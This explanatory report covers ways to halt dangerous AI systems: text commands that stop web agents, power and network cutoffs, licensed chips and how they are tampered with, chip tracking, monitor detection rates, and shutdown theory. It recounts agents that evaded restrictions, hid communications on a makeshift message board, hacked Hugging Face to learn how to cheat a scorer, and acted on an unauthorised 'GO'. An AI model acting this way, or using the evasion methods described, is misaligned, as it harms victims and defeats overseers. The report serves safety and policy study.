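The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. The researchers tested each model in three set-ups: reading text only, reading text and viewing images, and working under standing instructions to ignore any text meant to halt them. They also tested an uncensored Qwen model, which brought the total to thirteen combinations.

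Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the text, so Lee and colleagues calculated the halt rate as the share of the remaining runs that stopped on first reading the text. If 20 agents in 100 refuse at the outset and 40 halt at the text, the halt rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The researchers also ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 to check whether the texts would also stop legitimate agents.

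| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted, average of 13 combinations | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Imitation platform command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Tuned string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Nearly half of these agents halted because of text on a page, although TechTarget asserts that an agent with the option to ignore a kill-switch command will do so. The highest halt rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an image-reading agent running on Grok-4.3. But halt rates varied widely between models, averaging 46.2% across all four texts for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. Without any text, Gemma4 had completed 99.5% of the harmful requests. TechTarget's advice to keep the switch outside the agent's own reasoning therefore still looks right.

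An attacker can also instruct an agent in advance to ignore halting messages. When the researchers did this, AutoGuard's halting rate fell to 16.4% and the imitation command's to 7.7%. Removing a model's safety training weakened these two methods less. The uncensored model halted in 39.5% of runs with AutoGuard and 36.4% with the imitation command, though it ignored the legal notice almost completely.

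The more serious problem is that the two texts that worked best against malicious agents also stopped most of the legitimate ones. The legal notice stopped nearly all the legitimate agents and halted far fewer malicious ones than those two texts did. Lee and colleagues compare the imitation command and the legal notice to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a site unusable. They suggest that a website could limit the damage by placing the text only where misuse would do most harm, such as on payment pages or bulk data downloads.

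The success rate would probably be lower in real use, because the experiment ensured that every agent that reached the second page received the text. Outside the experiment, an agent might never visit the page, or its harness might remove the text. The researchers ran each test only once because of the cost, and they recorded whether agents halted, not whether harm occurred. They tested only web-browsing agents, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work through a company's internal software.

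The method also relies on agents' vulnerability to prompt injection, which developers are trying to remove. Criminals use this technique to hijack other people's agents through instructions hidden in web pages, and Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against it for 7 of the 30 agents they examined. An agent that has learned to ignore commands from strangers' websites may well ignore a command to halt. Lee and colleagues regard text commands to halt as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for stating what agents may do there. But that channel would restrain only agents whose builders chose to respect it.

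## Stopping the chips, data centres and networks

When a developer can't reach a copy of its model, somebody can still switch off or disconnect the chips that run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technical obstacle to controls that staff operate at a data centre. Controls built into the chips themselves have no working prototypes, and the paper gave them its lowest readiness rating.

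### Servers, power and network links

AI chips sit in servers, often eight to a server, and the servers sit in racks. Staff can switch off one server over the site's management network, or a whole rack by cutting its power supply. Everything else running on those machines stops too. A large model usually runs across several chips, so losing one chip normally stops the copy using it. But many cloud companies use software that restarts failed jobs on spare machines. Unless staff also cancel the job, it may be running again elsewhere in the building within minutes.

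The people who can cut the power to AI chips often don't own them. One company may own the building, another may install servers in it, and a third may rent those servers to run a model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a landlord using its control over a site. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips, lost its contract at a Malaysian data centre in April, and the landlord reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. A landlord who did this in an emergency would cut off all the tenant's customers, including those with no connection to the emergency.

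Cutting power to a whole site is harder from outside than from inside, because data centres are built to keep running through blackouts. When the grid fails, batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards, commonly with enough fuel for a day or more. Some of the largest AI sites also generate their own electricity. If an electricity company disconnected a site, someone on the premises would still have to shut down the generators and isolate the batteries to stop it quickly. Many data centres have an emergency power-off control, fitted in case of fire or electric shock, that disconnects the equipment from both the grid and the batteries. Using it also takes down the websites and databases of every other customer on that supply, and erases whatever the machines held in working memory, which may include evidence of what went wrong.

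Cutting the network links is less disruptive because the machines keep their power and data, so staff can reconnect them quickly and investigators can examine them. The site's operator can disable the routers that connect the building to outside networks. A telecoms company can disconnect only its own lines, and a large site usually buys lines from several companies. Other customers lose their connections too, unless the operator blocks only the addresses of the servers involved. But the model keeps running, and an agent can still act on anything it can reach inside the building. If agents were attacking someone over the internet, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, disconnecting them would probably end the attack, provided they had not already left copies or programs on other machines.

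All of these measures assume that somebody knows where the system is running. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system through its network address, but warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and points to other sources of information. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses, and electricity meters and infrared images can reveal large clusters of machines. However, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often the method gives false alarms.

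Physical controls are weakest against a system spread over many places. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to research that Ansari reviews. Machines in one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. Disconnecting one site might leave the rest of a run like this going. Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop a model that had spread widely across personal computers, and they list shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a subject for research. Even shutting down the wider internet would only isolate the copies from one another.

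### A chip that needs permission to run

A power switch also needs someone willing to use it, and an owner who has smuggled chips or defies a shutdown order won't be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains why it would be unreliable for a chip's maker or a government to turn it off by remote command. The signal might not reach a chip that is shielded, in an unknown location and offline, and the owner can take it offline by unplugging a cable.

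Petrie's chip therefore works only as long as it keeps receiving permission, so it eventually stops if its owner isolates it from the outside world. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle a train driver must keep holding for the train to move.

The permission takes the form of a digital licence. A regulator, or whoever else has the authority, holds a secret number called a private key and uses it to sign each licence. The chip contains the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. In Petrie's main design, a small circuit called a security block does the checking:

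1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the chip can't do useful work.
2. The block generates a long random number, known as a nonce. The chip's owner passes this on to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and the number. A used licence, or one copied from another chip, fails because the number is wrong.
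5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it authorises.
6. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work until a new licence arrives.

The chip itself never needs an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that licences could also be delivered on physical media, so a site that keeps its machines offline for security could still run them legally.

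A single block would be easy to bypass, so Petrie scatters thousands of them across each chip. Each does a simple job, such as routing data, that the chip needs to calculate correctly. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

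*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, had earlier proposed putting the check in one place, a hardened "security module" on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would keep the chip from running unless the chip's software was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. Comparing similar designs, Ansari notes that one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but is also a single point of failure.

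An expired licence could slow a chip rather than stop it. Under a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the chip would drop to 1% of its performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows either a shutdown or reduced capacity. In all these basic designs the licence covers the chip rather than the model, so withholding it restricts harmless work as well as dangerous work. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models, but he has not designed one.

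### How long a licence should last

The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips running day and night, and each gets a new licence exactly when the old one runs out, with renewal times spread evenly. If the regulator decides to stop the site, a chip that renewed just before the decision will keep running for a full licence period.

Now suppose that the regulator has no complaint about the site, but its licensing service breaks down for 12 hours. Every chip whose licence runs out during those hours stops until the service returns. With one-day licences, half the chips have less than 12 hours left when the breakdown begins. Those 5,000 chips stop for an average of six hours each, which costs 30,000 chip-hours of work. The same calculation for other periods gives these results:

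| Licence period | Longest wait before a chip stops | Chips that stop during a 12-hour breakdown | Work lost, in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 week | 1 week | about 710 | about 4,300 |
| 30 days | 30 days | about 170 | 1,000 |

The true loss could be larger, because a training run that uses thousands of chips may stall when a few of them stop.

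The regulator could let chips renew early. If each chip renews its one-day licence with 12 hours left, a 12-hour breakdown stops none of them. But a chip that has just renewed then has 36 hours of permission, so the longest wait for a chip to stop grows by half. Changing the numbers can't remove this trade-off, because a chip can't distinguish a refused licence from a breakdown of the regulator's computers. If chips must keep running through a 12-hour breakdown, some of them may run for at least 12 hours after the regulator wants them stopped.

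Petrie leans towards reliability and recommends licences that last long enough, for example days, to restore communication by other means, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device. Such licences would expire far too slowly to stop an agent in the middle of a cyberattack, so someone would still have to cut the power or the network. They are better suited to slower problems, such as an owner who keeps training a dangerous model after a regulator has ordered a stop.

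One complication is that the allowance counts work rather than calendar time, so an idle chip keeps its unused allowance for later. Another is that the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that had a blackout while the licensing service was down could not restart until the service was back.

### Tampering and stolen keys

The owner of a licensed chip has physical access to it and plenty of time to attack it. A company that only wants to avoid the rules would probably look for flaws in the software, and Ansari thinks existing protections can in principle deal with such attacks. A well-funded criminal group might attack the hardware. For example, it could disturb the voltage at the right instant to make a circuit skip its check, or edit the circuit with a focused ion beam.

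Petrie designed his blocks mainly against a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and 10,000 or more chips to unlock. His main defence is repetition. Voltage tricks are unreliable even against one circuit, and an attacker would have to make them work against thousands. He also places the security transistors right beside the working ones, so that trying to edit one kind risks breaking the other.

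Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add protection against attacks such as tampering with the voltage or measuring power use to extract secrets. Measuring power use isn't a danger to Petrie's main design, because a block that only verifies signatures holds no secrets. It is a danger to some of the alternative blocks that Petrie proposes in case the main one fails, because they store secret keys. Voltage tampering is a danger to both the main and alternative blocks.

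Even a government, with its better laboratories, would find it uneconomic to edit thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari thinks the greater danger is that a state could insert a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. Petrie would guard against this by auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips. For states that sign a treaty, Ansari would settle for chips on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as nuclear inspectors look for signs of interference.

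Stealing the regulator's private key would be simpler than any of this, and would let the thief sign unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie would require several independent parties to sign together, and would use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. His main design builds the public key permanently into the circuit to prevent tampering. If someone stole the matching private key, the authorities could not replace the public key on chips already sold, a drawback he doesn't discuss.

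Losing the key would be as bad as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips that depend on it would stop working permanently once their current permission expired. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each additional copy also has to be guarded.

### What today's chips can do

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, said in December 2025 that its graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which most AI runs, have no kill switches. The company opposes building them in because they would create ["single points of failure"]. But its chips already have many of the parts a kill switch would need. Before Nvidia's H100 GPU starts, it checks that its firmware (basic software) carries the manufacturer's signature, and it blocks a return to older versions. It can also send a cryptographically signed report on what it is running,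 a process called attestation.

These features protect cloud customers from one another and from tampered software. Their designers did not intend them to withstand an owner with laboratory equipment. Ansari adds that the secure mode on current GPUs does not yet cover work spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training. Intel now lists attestation for groups of H100 and B200 chips, so this limit may be easing, but checking a group of chips still falls far short of securing a training run that uses thousands.

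An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), proposes adding licences to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence would be a small file listing the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles it allows, and a serial number that prevents the chip from accepting the same licence twice. Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles, or about a week of continuous use for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He estimated that a prototype would take three months and a robust version six, and that chips could be using it within a year.

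This version would be easier to defeat. Owners could keep exploiting a flaw in one firmware release by never updating past it, and they could save up licences to use after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Memory also limits how quickly a chip could be stopped. The chip needs tamper-resistant storage to record used licences, and Petrie guesses that there may be room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip had room for 100 licences over five years, each would need to last about 18 days, which would also be the longest wait before the chip stopped. Chips could avoid this limit by requesting fresh permission each time, as in his later design, but that would make the system more complicated.

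Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or that manufacturers could make installation a condition of the warranty.

### Chip tracking in 2026

The products and laws that appeared in 2026 are for locating chips, not stopping them. In May, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available. Data centres install it to report the condition and location of their GPUs. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

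Nvidia's monitoring software only reads data. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden country but would have no technical means of deactivating it. The cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

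Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would suffice and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In principle, a regulator could withhold licences from any chip whose location couldn't be verified this way.

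The US Congress is considering a weaker requirement. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. There was no final text yet, and no vote had been held.

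The version that a House committee approved in March would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and would accept periodic on-site audits in place of any electronic device. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not require companies to install a remote shutdown function. An earlier draft went further and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

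Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the act, originally wanted to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a licence under export rules. The chip industry's trade association has called even tracking "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Its new rule for neoclouds makes Foster's account more believable, but doesn't show whether an off-switch would work.

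### Building the switches and replacing old chips

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the companies started in January 2027, licensed chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. CNAS proposes starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely, then adding hardware that reveals tampering, and finally hardware that resists it.

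Ansari classes embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. He gives remote disabling the same technical rating but calls it politically "speculative", because few countries would accept chips that a foreign government could turn off. Petrie's design lets a group of countries share the power to issue licences, but nobody has worked out the details.

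Only a few companies, in a few countries, can make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could now require switches in all of them. But China is investing heavily in making its own, and Ansari fears that these governments may lose the ability to impose a common design in about the time it would take to develop one.

Growth in the number of chips would help. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch from a certain date, chips without one would provide half of that computing power after ten months and less than 4% after four years. But the old chips could still run any model that they can run today, unless their owners installed the firmware version, and more efficient models would let them do more.

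## Detecting a dangerous system in time, including one that resists

A switch in a chip or a data centre is no use until somebody notices that a system has become dangerous. The best-documented case is the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had three warnings beforehand, but did not learn that the attackers were their own agents until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

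### Who noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The cut-off on 13 July comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the Italian technology company noze. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
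| Late May | Agents in training used a shared file service as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing this, but the work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents overloaded the file service, which failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests |
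| 8 July | The agents regained internet access and built a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents' network access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
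| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | |

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, and dates the first contact between the companies to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. By either date, the companies were in touch for at least three days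 before either realised that they were investigating the same agents. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, although it is unclear when.

Hugging Face did better, but it wasn't quick. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security signals, and it found the intrusion by connecting several of those signals. But noze reports that the defences had been producing signals during the attack, and nobody had raised their priority or connected them. The agents did much of the damage over a weekend, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

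Safety measures on other companies' models then slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They now advise other organisations to choose and test such a model before an emergency.

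The alert of 27 June is the most troubling entry in the table, because the monitoring tool worked. Staff discovered that the agents were using the file service as a message board. They may have let this continue because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. On 5 July they found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the file service, and they treated this as a security fault to repair. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have.

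The final stop was also slow. Five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first action against the test runs. In that time the agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too.

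### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its models by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. It requires them for all tool use by its more advanced Astra models.

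The revised procedure has four steps. Some details come from Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything worrying to larger automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and its actions.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the activity reaches it.
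3. The most severe alerts, such as a suspected breach of a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour.
4. The staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An agent could therefore run for an hour before anyone had to stop it, and stopping it takes more time. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that OpenAI has not published how long the whole process takes, from the first alert to the agent stopping.

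A fast system can do a lot in an hour. By noze's count, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of 320 an hour. But an hour would probably have been short enough to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to control of several groups of servers. If staff had applied the new rule to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

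The more important change is that uncertainty now counts in favour of a pause. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule still relies on their judgement, since someone who expects a hacking test to look suspicious could dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. It is also an internal rule that no outsider enforces. OpenAI described it on 2 September in a letter to 31 members of Congress, one of whom, Greg Casar, complained that the company had withheld other information they had asked for.

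OpenAI plans to rely less on people. It is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, and on tools that would halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. It eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but has given no date.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour, so the result gives little indication of how well they would catch behaviour nobody has seen before. The alert would also have helped only if it had been handled better than the one in June.

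Reading the chain of thought may become less useful, too. Fortune (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. In July the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the software that scored their work, so a monitor reading it could have found ample evidence of the deception.

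### How much a monitor misses

Automated monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, according to Axios's summary of Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs, and caught only eight in all ten.

If the monitor missed 20 attacks every time, caught 8 every time and caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, its average detection rate was between 23% and 47%. The 50% figure must therefore measure something else, possibly the share of attacks that the monitor caught at least once. The figures also may not describe Anthropic's present monitoring, because Opus 4.6 dates from February and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

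The monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks ten times in a row. If it had an even chance of catching each attack on each attempt, it would miss a given attack that many times in a row only about once in a thousand. The monitor evidently had blind spots, and running it again on the same behaviour would not remove them. A second monitor that worked differently might catch some of the attacks the first one missed.

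### Why false alarms limit automatic shutdown

A monitor can also raise the alarm over harmless behaviour. Suppose a company runs its models 1,000,000 times a day, and 10 of those runs are dangerous. Its monitor detects half of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it misses 5 dangerous runs and raises 5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only one alarm in about 200 is true.

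If each alarm took one person half an hour to check, the company would need about 63 people working eight-hour days. They would also get used to finding nothing and might dismiss a real alarm.

If the company instead stopped each flagged run automatically, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs a day to stop 5 dangerous ones. This would be worthwhile if a dangerous run did more than 200 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. That could easily be true if a stop only interrupted one task, which the user could restart. But if every alarm shut down the whole model, the service would go down about once every 86 seconds. The same arithmetic would apply to any law that made an alert alone enough to trigger a shutdown.

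The result depends heavily on how common dangerous behaviour is and how often the monitor errs. The figures in this table are also invented, and the monitor in each row detects half of the dangerous runs.

| Runs monitored | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 ordinary runs | 10 | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
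| 1,000,000 ordinary runs | 10 | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 runs of a risky test | 100 | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 98% |

The last row resembles OpenAI's situation in July, when hundreds of agents in one test were misbehaving. An automatic stop is much easier to justify there because most alarms would be true, and a mistaken stop would delay some research without cutting off any customers. OpenAI's plan to start with its own evaluations therefore makes sense.

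A company can reduce false alarms by adding a second check, as OpenAI does with its larger reviewers. If the second check in the first example dismissed 99% of the false alarms and 20% of the true alarms, 10 false ones and 4 true ones would remain. Staff could investigate all 14 properly, but 6 dangerous runs would go unnoticed instead of 5.

Another approach is to watch for events that almost never happen innocently. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires". A common example in computer security is a decoy password that no legitimate program has reason to use. Such an alarm is much more likely to be real, so a company could reasonably let it stop a run without waiting for a person. But it catches only systems that touch the decoy, and a capable agent might learn to recognise one.

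### Why a system might resist

A system that is hard to notice might also try to avoid being stopped, because it will usually make more progress towards almost any goal if it keeps running. It need not fear death or want freedom to do this. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with shutdown in its experiments, although other researchers dispute the reason.

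The July agents showed how persistence can have a similar effect. They were trying to solve hacking problems, and according to OpenAI they rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. When OpenAI rebuilt the file service, the agents lost their message board and their internet access, but they regained both within two days of the tests resuming. The agents treated the restrictions as obstacles to the task, which doesn't require a wish to defeat OpenAI's security staff.

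Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already knew how to produce the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

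### The Off-Switch Game

A machine might instead have a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, then all at Berkeley, worked out when it would have one. Their machine aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the person free to switch it off.

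Suppose that the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the person, and the machine thinks there is an 80% chance that it is worth +10. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Letting the person decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The last figure assumes that the person knows the true value and always allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad, so the −20 never happens. The machine does better by 4 points if it leaves the switch alone. It has a reason to accept control because it is uncertain and the person's decision contains information it lacks.

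The machine has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is certain that the action is good, it expects 10 points whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by asking. The person's mistakes also matter. Suppose the person decides wrongly a fixed share of the time, both stopping good actions and allowing bad ones. The last column shows how large that share can be before the machine would do better by not asking.

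| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a person who never errs | Gain over the next-best choice | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | about 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | any error at all |

In the first row, the machine's next-best choice is to switch itself off, which does no harm. The lower rows are dangerous because a machine that is 99% sure of itself would do better by ignoring a supervisor who is wrong one time in twenty, and people reviewing a thousand false alarms a day may well be wrong that often. Delay also weakens the machine's reason to defer. If waiting for an answer reduced its payoff by one point, a machine that was 95% sure would gain nothing by waiting.

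Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that when a person always decides correctly, letting that person decide is never worse than the other two choices, and that it is better whenever the machine thinks the action could be good or bad. They conclude that designers should keep a machine uncertain about its objective, though a machine that is too uncertain will be of little use.

The proof also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person. A machine with some other goal loses by being switched off, and the person's decision gives it no information useful for that goal. The July agents had learned to pursue a score, so the proof does not apply to them. The result also doesn't help if the machine is confident and mistaken, since it would then override the person in exactly the cases where it most needs correcting.

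OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it should not, and paused. Another agent, which had no right to approve anything, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

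### Interruptions and the shutdown problem

A machine that accepts interruption at first might learn to avoid it. Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot earns a reward for sorting boxes in a warehouse and a larger one for going outside to fetch more. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it back in.

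Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting indoors (both numbers are invented), but rain interrupts half its trips. Fetching then earns 5 points on average, so a robot that learns from its actual results will stay indoors, although its owner would still like it to fetch boxes whenever it is dry. The interruptions have changed what the robot tries to do. In another setting, the same process could teach a machine to avoid the person who can switch it off.

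Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods do not have this problem. One standard method, Q-learning, estimates the value of a step by assuming that the best available move will follow it. If someone forces the robot back indoors, it still values going outside at 10, because fetching the box would have been the best next move. Another method, Sarsa, uses the move that actually followed, so the interruption lowers its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong modified Sarsa to remove this bias.

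Their guarantee covers only what a machine learns in the long run, and only if it keeps exploring every situation and the interruptions are temporary. It is also limited to what the machine learns from being interrupted, so a machine could still work out by other means that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task. In addition, developers mostly train language models with methods that are more like Sarsa than Q-learning, in that they learn from what the model actually did.

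In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the agent he wants: one that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even to their own detriment.

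One of these conditions is that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and continuing to run to earn 100 points. It has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. If it could earn 101 points, it would prefer to keep running and would have a reason to keep people away from the button. If it could earn only 99, it would have a reason to get someone to press the button. The agent is safe only when it can earn exactly 100 points, which will almost never be the case in real situations.

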